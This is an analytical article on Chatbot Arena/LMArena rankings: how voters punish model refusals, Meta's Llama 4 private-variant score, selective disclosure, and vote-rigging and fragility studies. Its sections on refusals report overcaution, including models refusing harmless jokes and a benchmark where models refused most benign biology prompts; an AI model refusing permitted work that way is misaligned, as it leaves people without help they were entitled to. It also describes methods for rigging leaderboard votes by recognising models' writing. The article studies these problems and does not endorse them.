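Voters accept a warning much more readily than a refusal. When one user asked for a betting formula to recover losses, the model said it did not encourage gambling, then supplied formulas. Pasch calls such answers ethical disclaimers, and they won 27% of their battles against ordinary answers. If a request is dangerous, though, adding a warning doesn't make the instructions safer.

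The wording of a refusal also mattered. Among ethical refusals, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a win rate 9 percentage points higher, and the same increase in similarity to the prompt with a win rate 1.6 points higher. Pasch concludes that models should avoid stock phrases, explain themselves and offer alternatives. That is plausible, but models may also write longer explanations for prompts where users accept a refusal most easily.

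The experiment in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) gives better evidence that explanations help. Explanations raised participants' satisfaction with infrequent refusals from 1.23 to 1.91, but participants still preferred hallucinations (made-up answers) to refusals.

Voters' preference for answers over refusals matters for honesty because many technical refusals are honest admissions. A model without live data that is asked for the current gold price can either admit that it doesn't know or make up a figure. A voter who doesn't look up the price has no reason to prefer the admission. Technical refusals won only 13% of their battles against ordinary answers, though some of those answers may have been correct, which Pasch didn't check.

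### Refusals on sensitive prompts

Pasch ran OpenAI's moderation filter on every prompt that had drawn an ethical refusal, to see whether voters were more forgiving when a request was clearly unsafe. The filter, which checks for categories such as hate, violence and help with illegal acts, flagged the prompts in only 796 of the 2,655 refusals. The other 70% included refusals to tell light-hearted jokes or help someone cheat in a video game.

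| Prompt | Refusals | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 796 | 11% | 43% | 45% |
| Not flagged | 1,859 | 7% | 55% | 38% |

Voters judged refusals somewhat less harshly when the prompt was flagged, but those refusals still lost about four times as often as they won. Hate had the highest win rate of any category, at 17%, but that was only about seven wins in 41 refusals. The win rate for illegal activity was 15%, from 443 refusals.

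The breakdown by category may also contain a copying error. The percentages for sexual content (42 refusals) match those for violence (234 refusals) in every column, and two other categories also match each other in every column. The comparison between flagged and unflagged prompts doesn't depend on those rows.

### The same refusals before model judges

In a follow-up, Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, gave the same battles to two model judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. Each judge saw the prompt and both answers and chose the better one or called a tie. These are the results for ethical refusals, with a last column that counts ties as half a win:

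| Judge | Wins | Losses | Ties | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human voters | 8% | 51% | 41% | 28.5% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 50% | 19% | 40.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 27% | 58% | 15% | 34.5% |

Pasch emphasizes that refusals won nearly four times as often when GPT-4o was the judge as when people voted. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the model judges seldom give ties. Ethical refusals lost about as often with GPT-4o as with human voters, and more often with Llama. Many of the extra wins probably come from battles that people would have called a tie.

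The model judges, Llama and GPT-4o, were more lenient than human voters towards ethical refusals but not technical ones. After Pasch controlled for length, similarity to the prompt and the opponent's kind of answer, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 32 percentage points with human voters, 23 with Llama and 12 with GPT-4o. A technical refusal lowered it by 20 points with both human voters and GPT-4o, and by 29 with Llama.

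Pasch calls the model judges' leniency towards refusals a "moderation bias" and suspects that it comes from safety training, though he didn't test that. GPT-4o may also have favoured answers that resembled its own. Pasch takes no position on whether the people or the models were right. He also didn't separate the judges' decisions by how sensitive the prompt was, so the judges may have been just as lenient towards needless refusals. Replacing human voters with model judges would therefore reduce the ranking penalty for refusing, but it wouldn't necessarily make the ranking a better measure of safety.

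### Who votes, and on what

Chatbot Arena's voters choose to take part, and in its 2024 paper LMSYS expected most of them to be hobbyists and researchers who like trying out new models. About 77% of the conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese, and no other language reached 2%. The researchers grouped the prompts by topic into 600 clusters, including poetry, coding, mathematics and medical questions, and the largest held only about 1% of the prompts. That variety suits a general ranking but leaves few votes on any one safety topic.

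A later public release, LMArena (2025), has a different mix of languages. Its conversations, about 140,000 from 17 April to 25 July 2025, are in over 100 languages, with slightly more than half in English. About a third of the prompts counted as hard. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a version of this release, has 128,287 comparisons among 53 models.

The main fields LMArena describes include tags for mathematics, creative writing, hard prompts, instruction following and code. None marks prompts about safety or gives a voter's age, country or occupation. Researchers therefore can't use these fields to check whether parents judge refusals differently from programmers, or whether the voters resemble the people who use chatbots at work or school.

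The language of the prompt is a crude substitute for such information. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, divided LMArena's votes into four groups by language. Their method selected only Gemini 2.5 Pro when all votes were pooled. When they optimized for the worst-served group, it selected a mix of Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. If the best model depends this much on the language group, the penalty for refusing may vary between groups too. The French government set up its own arena, *compar:IA* (2026), partly because participation in existing arenas is heavily concentrated in English.

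The 2024 data suggest that few battles test whether a model will refuse a harmful request, since 3% of requests were flagged. Pasch's 2,655 ethical refusals came from between 2.7% and 5.3% of his battles, because a battle can contain one or two refusals. The refusals on flagged prompts came from between 0.8% and 1.6%. These figures leave out battles in which both models may have given harmful help, because he did not run the filter on prompts that both models answered.

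The site's own moderation may also affect which prompts appear in the data. It evidently didn't keep all unsafe prompts from voters, since Pasch ran OpenAI's filter himself and found hundreds of refusals on prompts it flagged. But if the operators blocked the most dangerous prompts or left them out of the public data, they removed the cases in which refusing is most clearly right.

Votes are harder to interpret since a 2025 change to LMArena, which now lets users continue a conversation after voting and passes the winning answer to the next two models as part of it. About 30% of votes come after the first in their session. Because refusals rarely win, models in these later rounds more often have to continue from an answer that complied than from a refusal.

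### Safe conduct or over-refusal

The low win rate could mean that voters punish models for behaving safely, or that they rightly punish models for refusing harmless requests. The second explanation has some support, since 70% of the ethical refusals came on prompts that the filter didn't flag. But the filter covers only certain categories and can miss a harmful request that is politely worded, so some of those refusals may have been justified.

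Over-refusal is still common in some fields. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biology prompts labelled benign, borderline or dual-use (useful for research but also for causing harm). Three models refused more than half of the benign prompts, which the researchers had written as legitimate research requests. GPT-5.5 refused benign prompts more often (57.9%) than borderline ones (51.9%). DeepSeek R1 refused 0.4% of the benign prompts and none of the dual-use ones. Ranking safety by refusal rate would put GPT-5.5 far ahead of DeepSeek R1, while voters who dislike refusals would favour DeepSeek R1. Neither ranking would show whether a model can tell dangerous requests from harmless ones.

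Over-refusal can't easily explain the whole penalty, however. If voters objected only to needless refusals, justified ones should win most of their battles against harmful answers. Ethical refusals won 4% of their battles against ordinary answers. Even if all those wins came on harmful prompts, refusals could have won half of the harmful-prompt battles only if such prompts made up at most 8% of the total. The filter flagged the prompt for 30% of ethical refusals. That share may be lower in battles against ordinary answers, since both models are probably more likely to refuse when a prompt is flagged, but it would have to be much lower for over-refusal to explain the whole penalty. More likely, voters dislike many justified refusals too.

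Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, points out that Pasch's analysis does not establish cause and effect. Prompts that draw refusals differ from other prompts, and users may react to those differences. This objection is weaker when one model refuses and the other gives an ordinary answer, because both received the same prompt. Kireyev's own study compared near-identical prompts that the same model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, and checked whether the user sent another message. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with enough data, refusals made users about 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue. The other six showed no clear effect. Users outside battles also often dislike refusals, but to varying degrees, so the penalty may be larger or smaller elsewhere than on Chatbot Arena.

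Pasch didn't have the labels needed to separate justified refusals from needless ones. Reviewers would first have to judge whether each request was harmful, without seeing how the models responded. They would then have to read the answer that competed with the refusal, because a model may answer a dangerous question without saying anything dangerous. If voters punish only needless refusals, refusals should beat harmful answers and lose to harmless ones. Refusals should lose to both kinds of answer if voters punish refusal itself.

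Researchers could do much of this with the 2025 release, which includes both answers in full and records "both are bad" separately from ties. At the refusal rate in Pasch's data, Stanford's version would contain about 6,800 ethical refusals, though newer models may refuse less often. Researchers can't tell from the release why people voted, and the voter is nearly always the person whose request the model declined. Showing the same pairs of answers to people who hadn't made the request would help distinguish judgements about safety from disappointment at getting no answer.

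Asking voters about ethics might not be enough. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), participants rated how ethically appropriate a chatbot's responses were. How the chatbot responded explained about 22% of the variation in their ratings, while the user's intent explained 0.04%. Voters may therefore need to know what the user was trying to do and have clear instructions on how much weight to give it.

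## Private testing before release and the Llama 4 case

If voters penalize refusals, a developer can learn that from the votes and release a model that refuses less. Chatbot Arena made this kind of learning easy by letting developers enter private variants (unreleased versions of a model under code names) and see their scores, which the operators did not publish. In April 2025, Meta advertised a Chatbot Arena score from a different model than the one it had released.

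### The Llama 4 score

Early that month, Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In the announcement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Meta wrote that "an experimental chat version" of Maverick had scored 1417. That score was just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and above OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*.

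People who tried the released Maverick were puzzled because it didn't seem better than the models ranked below it. The likely reason, given in the press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, is that Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality".

LMArena, which ran Chatbot Arena, responded with a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 8 April. LMArena said that Meta hadn't interpreted its policy the way it expected developers to, and that Meta should have made clear that it had customized the model to suit human preferences. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the model's battles. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that in these battles the experimental Maverick consistently gave longer and more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons.

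LMArena then tested the released Maverick. According to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*, it ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been available for some time. Wiggers reported in *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models* that LMArena's operators apologized and changed their policies.

The votes could all have been honest, and the score of 1417 may well have been accurate for the model tested. But voters in a blind comparison cannot check whether the code-named model is the one the developer will release.

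### Twenty-seven code names

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated how common private testing was. Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta and has models on the leaderboard. They disclose this and explain that they became suspicious when one of Cohere's open-weight models appeared in fewer battles than proprietary ones.

The researchers combined several sources covering about 2 million battles, 243 public models and 42 developers. LMArena removed private variants from the data it released, so they also ran a script that visited Chatbot Arena about 150 times a day between January and March 2025. In each battle, the script asked both models who they were, which disqualified the battle from the rankings. It then asked something trivial, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie. The script collected 5,864 battles.

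The researchers attributed 27 private variants on the main leaderboard to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. They found another 16 from Meta on the leaderboard for models that interpret images. They found none from academic laboratories.

These attributions rely on the models' descriptions of themselves, which aren't always reliable. Several variants identified themselves as ChatGPT, but the researchers concluded that they belonged to LMArena's own work on routing prompts between models. The evidence for Meta's variants also varies a lot. The variant "kronus" named Meta or Llama 73 times, while two others did so only once each. Still, LMArena confirmed that it had helped Meta test Llama 4 before release, and it didn't dispute the count in its published reply. The count may be slightly off, but Meta clearly tested many variants.

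Singh and colleagues had no access to the variants' scores, so they couldn't show that Meta picked the highest-scoring one. They do point to suggestive timing in November 2024, when a Gemini model took first place on the 14th, a ChatGPT model replaced it on the 20th, and another Gemini model took first place on the 21st. They doubt that a developer could do this without testing several variants at once.

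### What the best of 27 gains

Selective disclosure means testing several variants of a model, publishing the best score and withholding the rest. This inflates the published score even if the variants are equally good.

Suppose a developer enters 27 equally good variants and each receives 3,000 votes. Each measured score has a standard error of about 6.3 points on the chess scale. Any one score has about a 2.3% chance of being at least two standard errors too high. The chance that none of the 27 is that high is 0.9772 to the 27th power, or about 54%, so the highest score is at least two standard errors too high about 46% of the time. On average, the highest score is 2.0 standard errors, or 12.7 points, above the true value.

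That is most of the 16-point gap between Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5 on Arena's November 2026 leaderboard. With only 1,000 votes per variant, luck would add about 22 points on average. Votes cast after the selection don't share this bias. If the operators add 3,000 new votes to the original 3,000, the expected inflation falls by half, and with 27,000 new votes it falls to about 1.3 points.

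Real variants differ in quality, so the highest scorer is usually both lucky and better than average. These are the average results for 27 variants with 3,000 votes each, assuming that their true scores follow a normal distribution:

| Standard deviation of the true scores | Winner's measured lead over the average variant | Real advantage | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 12.7 | 0 | 12.7 |
| 10 points | 23.7 | 16.9 | 6.8 |
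| 20 points | 41.9 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

As the variants become more different, the developer gains more from choosing among them, and a smaller share of that gain comes from luck. In the last row, about nine-tenths of the lead would remain no matter how many new votes were collected, because voters prefer the winner's answers.

Singh and colleagues also tested this on Chatbot Arena itself. They submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling the operators that they were the same model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had an interval of roughly ±21 points, so the 17-point difference could easily be due to chance. A developer can still benefit from such differences by publishing only the higher score.

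Two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, so voters probably had some real preference between the two. Both versions had been final candidates for release, and Cohere's internal tests had rated both highly. A developer could easily use arena scores to choose between such candidates.

### Unequal access to the votes and prompts

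Private testing also gives developers data. A developer that hosts its own model receives every prompt users send to that model and can train on them. Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

Singh and colleagues estimated from each developer's share of battles that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models had received 29.7%, and another 41 fully open-source models had received 8.8%. The gap is smaller per model. The 119 proprietary models received 61.4%, or about 0.5% each on average, compared with 0.36% for an open-weight model and 0.21% for a fully open-source one. Much of OpenAI's and Google's advantage therefore came from having many models on the site.

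Some of their individual models also appeared in more battles. On 31 January 2025, an unreleased Google variant called "enigma" appeared in 52 of the 152 battles that the script sampled (34%). No model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI appeared in more than about 3% of sampled battles on any day with enough data.

The researchers fine-tuned three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters to see how much this data could help. Each copy got the same amount of training but a different proportion of Chatbot Arena data. The rest of the data came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. The researchers compared each copy with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also evaluated the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

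| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The increase from 23.5% to 49.9% is the 112% relative gain that the paper reports. The MMLU scores fell slightly, so the training didn't make the model more knowledgeable in general. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain was specific to Chatbot Arena. Ordinary chat data from another site might have helped too, since much of the material that the Arena data replaced was quite different from chat. The model may also have memorized some prompts, since 7.3% of those that Cohere received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

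The operators could also stop showing a model to voters. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had averaged ten battles or fewer between 3 March and 23 April 2025, although the operators' code listed only 47 models as retired. The 205 included 80% of the proprietary models and nearly 90% of the open ones.

Removing a model can distort a ranking if the prompts change afterwards. In one of the paper's simulations, model B beat model D 90% of the time on one kind of task but only 20% of the time on another. Removing D before the second kind became common changed the final order of all four models. A safety ranking would have this problem whenever users found new ways to attack models, because a retired model's score would come entirely from the older attacks.

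### The operators' reply

The operators first responded publicly that they publish a score only for the model a developer releases, which prevents the developer from reporting its highest test result. Willison thought this did not solve the problem, because a developer can still test dozens of variants and release the one with the highest score, and nobody outside learns how the others scored.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena welcomes some of the paper's recommendations but disputes several of its findings. The researchers revised some passages in later versions of the paper.

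| Finding | LMArena's reply | Later versions of the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Private testing can add 100 points | The simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores; luck adds about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes | About 50 points for 20 unequal variants, with a separate calculation for identical ones |
| Identical models received different scores | The intervals overlap, and the authors left them out | The intervals appear, and the finding stays |
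| Open-source models received 8.8% of the data | Open models make up 40.9% if open-weight models count | 8.8% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight ones |
| Arena data can improve performance by 112% | ArenaHard is a fixed test with a model judge, so the result doesn't apply to Chatbot Arena | The conference abstract specifies ArenaHard |
| An unstated policy favours large developers | The policy has been public since March 2024, and any developer can submit variants | The finding stays |

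The dispute over the 100 points is mostly about what counts as bias. The operators accept in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that luck inflates the best score, but they say the effect is small and disappears as new votes arrive. They object to counting real differences between variants as bias, because they see helping developers find their best model as part of what a benchmark is for.

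The paper and LMArena give similar estimates of the gain from luck alone. For 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, the paper's formula gives 17.7 points and LMArena's simulation gives about 11. The formula is an approximation that runs somewhat high, and the exact average for normally distributed errors is about 14. The larger figures in the paper come from real differences between the variants. Those figures are not fully consistent, since a summary box in the revised version still gives about 100 points from just 10 variants, while the main text gives 50 points from 20.

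The operators are right that a real advantage isn't a statistical error. If voters prefer one variant, its higher score accurately reflects their preference. But this defence relies on "best" meaning "most popular with these voters", an assumption that a safety ranking would have to question. It also leaves the complaint about fairness partly unresolved, because a developer who can test 27 variants has an advantage over one who submits a single model without knowing how voters will react.

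LMArena is also right about the 8.8%, though the dispute is mainly about definitions. The paper's figures for the two kinds of open model add up to 38.5%, which is close to LMArena's 40.9%. The objection to the training experiment is partly fair, because a model judge's preferences on 500 prompts can't establish how much a model would gain from human voters. The paper does report that ArenaHard's rankings correlate at 98.6% with Chatbot Arena's, but that correlation comes from comparing existing models and might not hold for a model trained on similar prompts.

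On equal access, LMArena replied that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, more than it had helped OpenAI or xAI test. Singh and colleagues answered that Cohere's private variants were part of their experiment, and that the company had never used private testing before. LMArena also promised to state explicitly in a future policy that every developer may test several variants. That suggests the existing policy wasn't explicit, so a smaller developer could have read it and not known this was allowed.

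*The Leaderboard Illusion* no longer names Meta, Google or OpenAI in its 2025 NeurIPS abstract, which says that one provider tested 27 private variants before releasing a model that ranked second. The abstract keeps the main accusation, including the claim that selective disclosure biases the scores.

### The policy in 2026

LMArena first proposed that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, the released model's score would be marked as provisional until the model had collected 2,000 fresh votes. The policy that LMArena (2025) published in September is broader but less precise. It marks the score of any model tested anonymously before release as preliminary until the model has "enough" fresh votes, regardless of how many variants the developer tested.

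Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (30 April 2026) adds rules for models that appear on the leaderboard shortly before their official release. The developer must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and must make that model public within two weeks. If the models differ, Arena removes the score until it can test the public one. These rules address the Llama 4 case fairly directly, though they depend on someone noticing the difference.

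The April policy also let developers choose a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. A system prompt can make a model friendlier or less inclined to refuse, so the same model could behave differently in a battle and in the developer's own product. The October 2026 version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, leaves out this permission but doesn't specify which system prompt developers must use.

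Private testing continues under the October policy. Arena shares the results only with the developer, who can withdraw the model before the test ends. Arena sets no fixed limit on the number of variants, beyond what its systems can handle. Singh and colleagues had recommended capping the number, perhaps at three variants at a time, and permanently publishing every score, but Arena adopted neither proposal.

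It did adopt others at least partly. Since June 2025, the operators have publicly listed the models they retire from battles. In September 2025, the policy still gave higher-scoring models more battles, but by April 2026 each public model's chance of appearing was "typically uniform", with some exceptions. Arena reweights the votes to address the effect of unequal sampling on rankings, but developers of frequently sampled models still receive extra prompts.

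Outsiders may have less data for checking all this than they once expected. LMArena promised in its *Chatbot Arena Policy* to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025. In the October 2026 policy, it promises only portions of the data. The older policy also allowed the release of votes on unlisted models under the label "anonymous", so LMArena had already considered a way to publish private results without revealing a developer's plans.

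### Private testing in a safety ranking

A safety ranking is only useful if it covers the model that people use. A small change in training or in the system prompt could alter how a model handles a question about suicide or explosives, even if its general ability stays the same. Meta's experimental Maverick differed visibly from the released one, including in the length of its answers and its use of emoticons. A difference in how often a model gives dangerous help could be much harder to notice, particularly if the two versions write in the same style.

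A developer that chooses a variant by its arena score can also end up with a less cautious model without intending to. Suppose each percentage point of refusals lowers a variant's score by about 1.6 points, as Pasch's data imply. Suppose also that 27 variants are otherwise equally good but refuse 10% of prompts on average, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. After 3,000 votes each, the variant with the highest score would refuse about 6.4% of prompts on average, roughly a third less than the average variant. That could be an improvement if the missing refusals were needless, but the developer couldn't tell from the score whether they were.

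If Arena ran a safety leaderboard under its October policy, a developer could test a variant, find that it scored badly and withdraw it. The policy limits how long this could hide a problem in a released model, because once Arena starts testing a public model, the developer can't stop the test and Arena publishes the result. But people may already be relying on the model by then, and Arena doesn't promise to test every released model.

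The scores of unreleased variants also matter. Suppose 20 of a developer's 27 variants gave dangerous medical advice and the developer released one of the other seven. Readers would have good reason to examine that model more closely, because the training process behind it usually produced unsafe variants. Those failures are evidence about how well the developer can control what it builds, whereas failures in chat quality mostly concern only the developer.

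Scored safety tests have the same weakness. If a developer tests 27 variants on 1,000 prompts each, and every variant has a true failure rate of 1%, the average variant will fail about ten times, but the lowest count among the 27 will be about four on average. A developer that published only that result would report a failure rate of 0.4%, less than half the true rate. Unlike an Elo score, this figure might be used directly to decide whether the model is safe enough to use.

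For both methods, the simplest correction is to test the released model again and ignore the results that led to its selection. This is feasible on an arena: in July 2026, Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards. Retesting removes the luck, but the released model would still be the variant that voters liked best. The 2,000 new votes that LMArena first proposed would also be far too few to reveal a difference in rare failures.

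Publishing the number of variants and their anonymized scores would let readers estimate how much luck contributed to the winning score and see whether the other variants had performed badly. Developers might respond by doing more of their testing elsewhere, which would deprive Arena's users of early access to new models. That tradeoff seems reasonable for a safety ranking.

Private testing may also make it easier to cheat. Singh and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena told developers when a test began and which code name their model had. The researchers didn't investigate whether anyone misused this information, but a developer's employees could have used it to find their own model in battles and vote for it.

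## Vote manipulation and rankings that turn on a few votes

A developer's employees can often recognize their own model's writing in a blind battle, even without a code name. Models differ in their wording, and voters can choose prompts that bring out the differences. Anyone who can tell which model wrote an answer can vote for a favourite regardless of the answer's quality.

### Recognizing a model by its answers

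*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) measured how accurately a model can be identified from its answers. The group included researchers at Google and members of the Chatbot Arena team. They collected 50 answers per prompt from each of 22 models, then trained a simple classifier for each prompt to separate one model's answers from the rest. Using only word counts, the classifiers were right more than 95% of the time for most models when the prompts were well chosen.

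Those tests used equal numbers of answers from the target model and from other models. The target is much rarer in a real arena: with 129 models in equal rotation, any one of them appears in about 16 of every 1,000 battles. A classifier that errs 5% of the time would catch about 15 of those appearances, but it would also raise about 50 or more false alarms. Most of the attacker's votes would go to the wrong models. Those mistaken votes would largely cancel out, though they might attract attention.

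The researchers next simulated an attack on a copy of 1.67 million real votes. The attacker voted for the target model in battles where it recognized that model, and skipped the rest.

| Target | Change in rank | False votes | Battles viewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 3rd to 1st | 1,668 | 110,000 |
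| LLaMA-13B | 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Moving a model by one place usually took fewer than 1,000 votes. An attacker can also vote against a model, but pushing GPT-4o down from third to fourth took 3,125 votes. The main obstacle was the number of battles, since the attacker had to look at around 60 for every vote.

### Votes in battles between other models

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that attackers can also use battles that don't include the model they want to promote, rather than skipping them. A Bradley-Terry fit estimates all the scores together, so a vote between two other models can change the promoted model's rank.

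A model can overtake a rival without taking part in any new battles. In an invented example, a favourite F, a rival R and a weaker model W fight 100 battles per pair. R beats F 51 to 49, and both beat W 60 to 40, so R leads F by about 4.7 points on the Elo scale used in chess. If W then wins ten extra battles against R, F leads R by about 8.5 points.

Min and colleagues simulated this kind of attack on about 1.7 million past votes. When the attacker knew every model's identity and cast 20,000 votes, the favourite rose about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker voted only in the favourite's own battles. In another test, the favourite appeared in none of the new battles but still rose from 92nd place to 87th or 86th, depending on the method. The researchers also claim that a few hundred votes can improve a model's rank, but these larger gains took 20,000, a little over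 1% of the total.

This attack requires recognizing every model, which is harder than recognizing one. The researchers' classifier picked the right model out of 25 about 79% of the time. In a smaller simulation with those 25 models and about 23,000 votes, an attacker who relied on the classifier still raised their chosen model by three to five places on average. The researchers also collected 360 answers from three models on the live site, without casting votes, and the classifier correctly identified the model behind 328 of them.

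### Careless votes and a test on the live site

For *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) ran a program on the live Chatbot Arena site on 13 October 2024. It entered 100 prompts, read the answers and voted, and it got past the site's bot detection. The program voted only for ties, to avoid distorting the ranking. A tie still pulls the scores of two unequal models together, but 100 ties among about two million votes would hardly matter.

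About 20% of the answers came from the Yi-Lightning family of models, which was released two days later. The operators had probably been showing these models more often to collect votes before the release. A developer that knew about such a period could reach its own model in far fewer battles.

The rest of the study was a simulation using 55,000 published votes on 64 models. The researchers replaced some of the votes with random ones to imitate careless visitors. In a separate test, they added hostile voters who always chose a particular model.

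| Model | Original rank | With 10% careless votes | With 10% hostile votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 21 | 21 | 17 |
| Llama-2-13B | 39 | 34 | 28 |
| Mistral-7B | 36 | 41 | 29 |

Careless votes moved one model up five places and another down five. They shrink the gaps between scores without favouring any model, so whether a model rises or falls is largely luck. When 5% of votes were careless, Llama-2-13B fell two places. When 10% of votes were hostile, all three models moved in the intended direction. Nobody knows what share of real voters are careless.

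Careless voters are hard to spot because careful voters disagree too. Zhao and colleagues had four computer science students rate answers to open-ended questions on qualities such as reasoning and writing style, with no time limit. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 at chance level, 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from −0.12 to 0.27. If operators removed everyone who disagreed with the majority, they would remove many conscientious voters.

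The researchers suggest comparing each person's overall ranking of the models with everyone else's, since people agree more about models than about single answers. But the 1.67 million votes in the Google and Chatbot Arena study came from about 477,000 users, an average of 3.5 votes each, far too few to infer most people's rankings.

### When two votes decide first place

A ranking can depend on a few votes even if nobody has cheated. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of votes they could delete to change the top-ranked model.

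Trying every possible set of deletions would take far too long, so the researchers estimated how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, deleted the votes that contribute most, and fully refitted the scores. The refit confirms each reversal they report, but the method can miss others.

| Data | Judges | Votes | Deletions that change the leader | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
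| Chatbot Arena | Public | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | Public | 29,845 | 28 | 0.094% |
| WebDev Arena | Public | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | Public | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

The two Chatbot Arena votes determined which of two GPT-4 versions ranked higher. In each vote, one of these versions had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other.

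These deletions are the worst case. When the researchers deleted 1% of the votes at random, the Chatbot Arena leader kept first place in 77 of 100 trials, and the leaders in the other datasets kept it every time. The two GPT-4 versions were practically level, so deleting very few votes was enough to swap them. Confidence intervals can show such near-ties, but they don't remove the problem. When the researchers ranked models by their intervals, which lets several share first place, deleting 29 votes was enough to change the group at the top of Chatbot Arena.

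The researchers also tried their method on basketball, where deleting 17 of 109,892 NBA games changed the top-ranked team. Basketball results don't depend on anyone's taste, so a ranking can be this fragile even without bad judges.

The ranking on MT-bench was much harder to change. Huang and colleagues think this is probably because MT-bench uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, but they didn't test this. The experts can't be the whole explanation, because the ranking was also fairly stable with a language model as the judge. MT-bench compares only six models, so the leader may have been further ahead, and the researchers found that models with closer scores were easier to swap.

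Vote manipulation and rankings that depend on a few votes need different remedies. Requiring voters to log in can keep out false votes, but a few genuine votes can still decide the order of two equally good models. The ranking should list those models as tied.

### Defences and their cost

By January 2025, Chatbot Arena had bot protection, limits on how often people could vote, and a check for users with unusual voting patterns. Huang, Nasr and colleagues reported that the operators were adding logins and reCAPTCHA, Google's test for bots. In the same paper, the operators said they knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking.

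That is only weak evidence that nobody had tried, since a careful attacker can look like an ordinary voter. The site's defences evidently didn't block the script that Singh and colleagues ran for three months to count private variants.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimate that an attack would cost about $440 if the leaderboard had no defences, nearly all of it for training the classifiers. Requiring logins would add the price of each extra account, but it may also put off honest visitors who prefer to stay anonymous. Voting limits would increase the number of accounts an attacker needs. The operators could also reject repeated prompts, which would force an attacker to train a new classifier for every battle at about $2.20 each. At that price, moving Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth to first would have cost about $450,000. But a developer has cheaper ways to recognize its own model, so rejecting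 repeated prompts would mainly deter outsiders.

The check for unusual voters works against an attacker who votes at random in battles without the favourite, but not against one who follows the public ranking in those battles. The operators could try to catch the second kind by publishing slightly altered scores and looking for voters who follow them, but this would make the public ranking less accurate. Min and colleagues found that an attacker could also hide by casting about 20% normal votes. The check then caught only 20% of the attacks, and the attacker lost less than 15% of the gain in rank.

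Min and colleagues also tried discarding surprising votes. Their strictest filter removed every vote in which a model lost despite a predicted win rate above 70%. Rigged votes still raised the target model six or seven places, compared with nine or ten under the loosest filter. Such a filter could do harm on a safety ranking, because if a normally reliable model gave dangerous advice and lost to a much weaker one, the filter would delete the vote that recorded the failure.

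### Honest votes on hand-picked prompts

In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that need no false votes. They worked offline with about 100,000 published LMArena votes on 55 models.

In one attack, supporters of a model send only prompts that suit it, then vote honestly. The researchers simulated this by finding the language in which a model ranked highest and adding up to 10,000 copies of past battles in that language. Reka Core rose from 33rd to 18th with prompts in Hungarian. Some models changed rank after only 500 extra battles.

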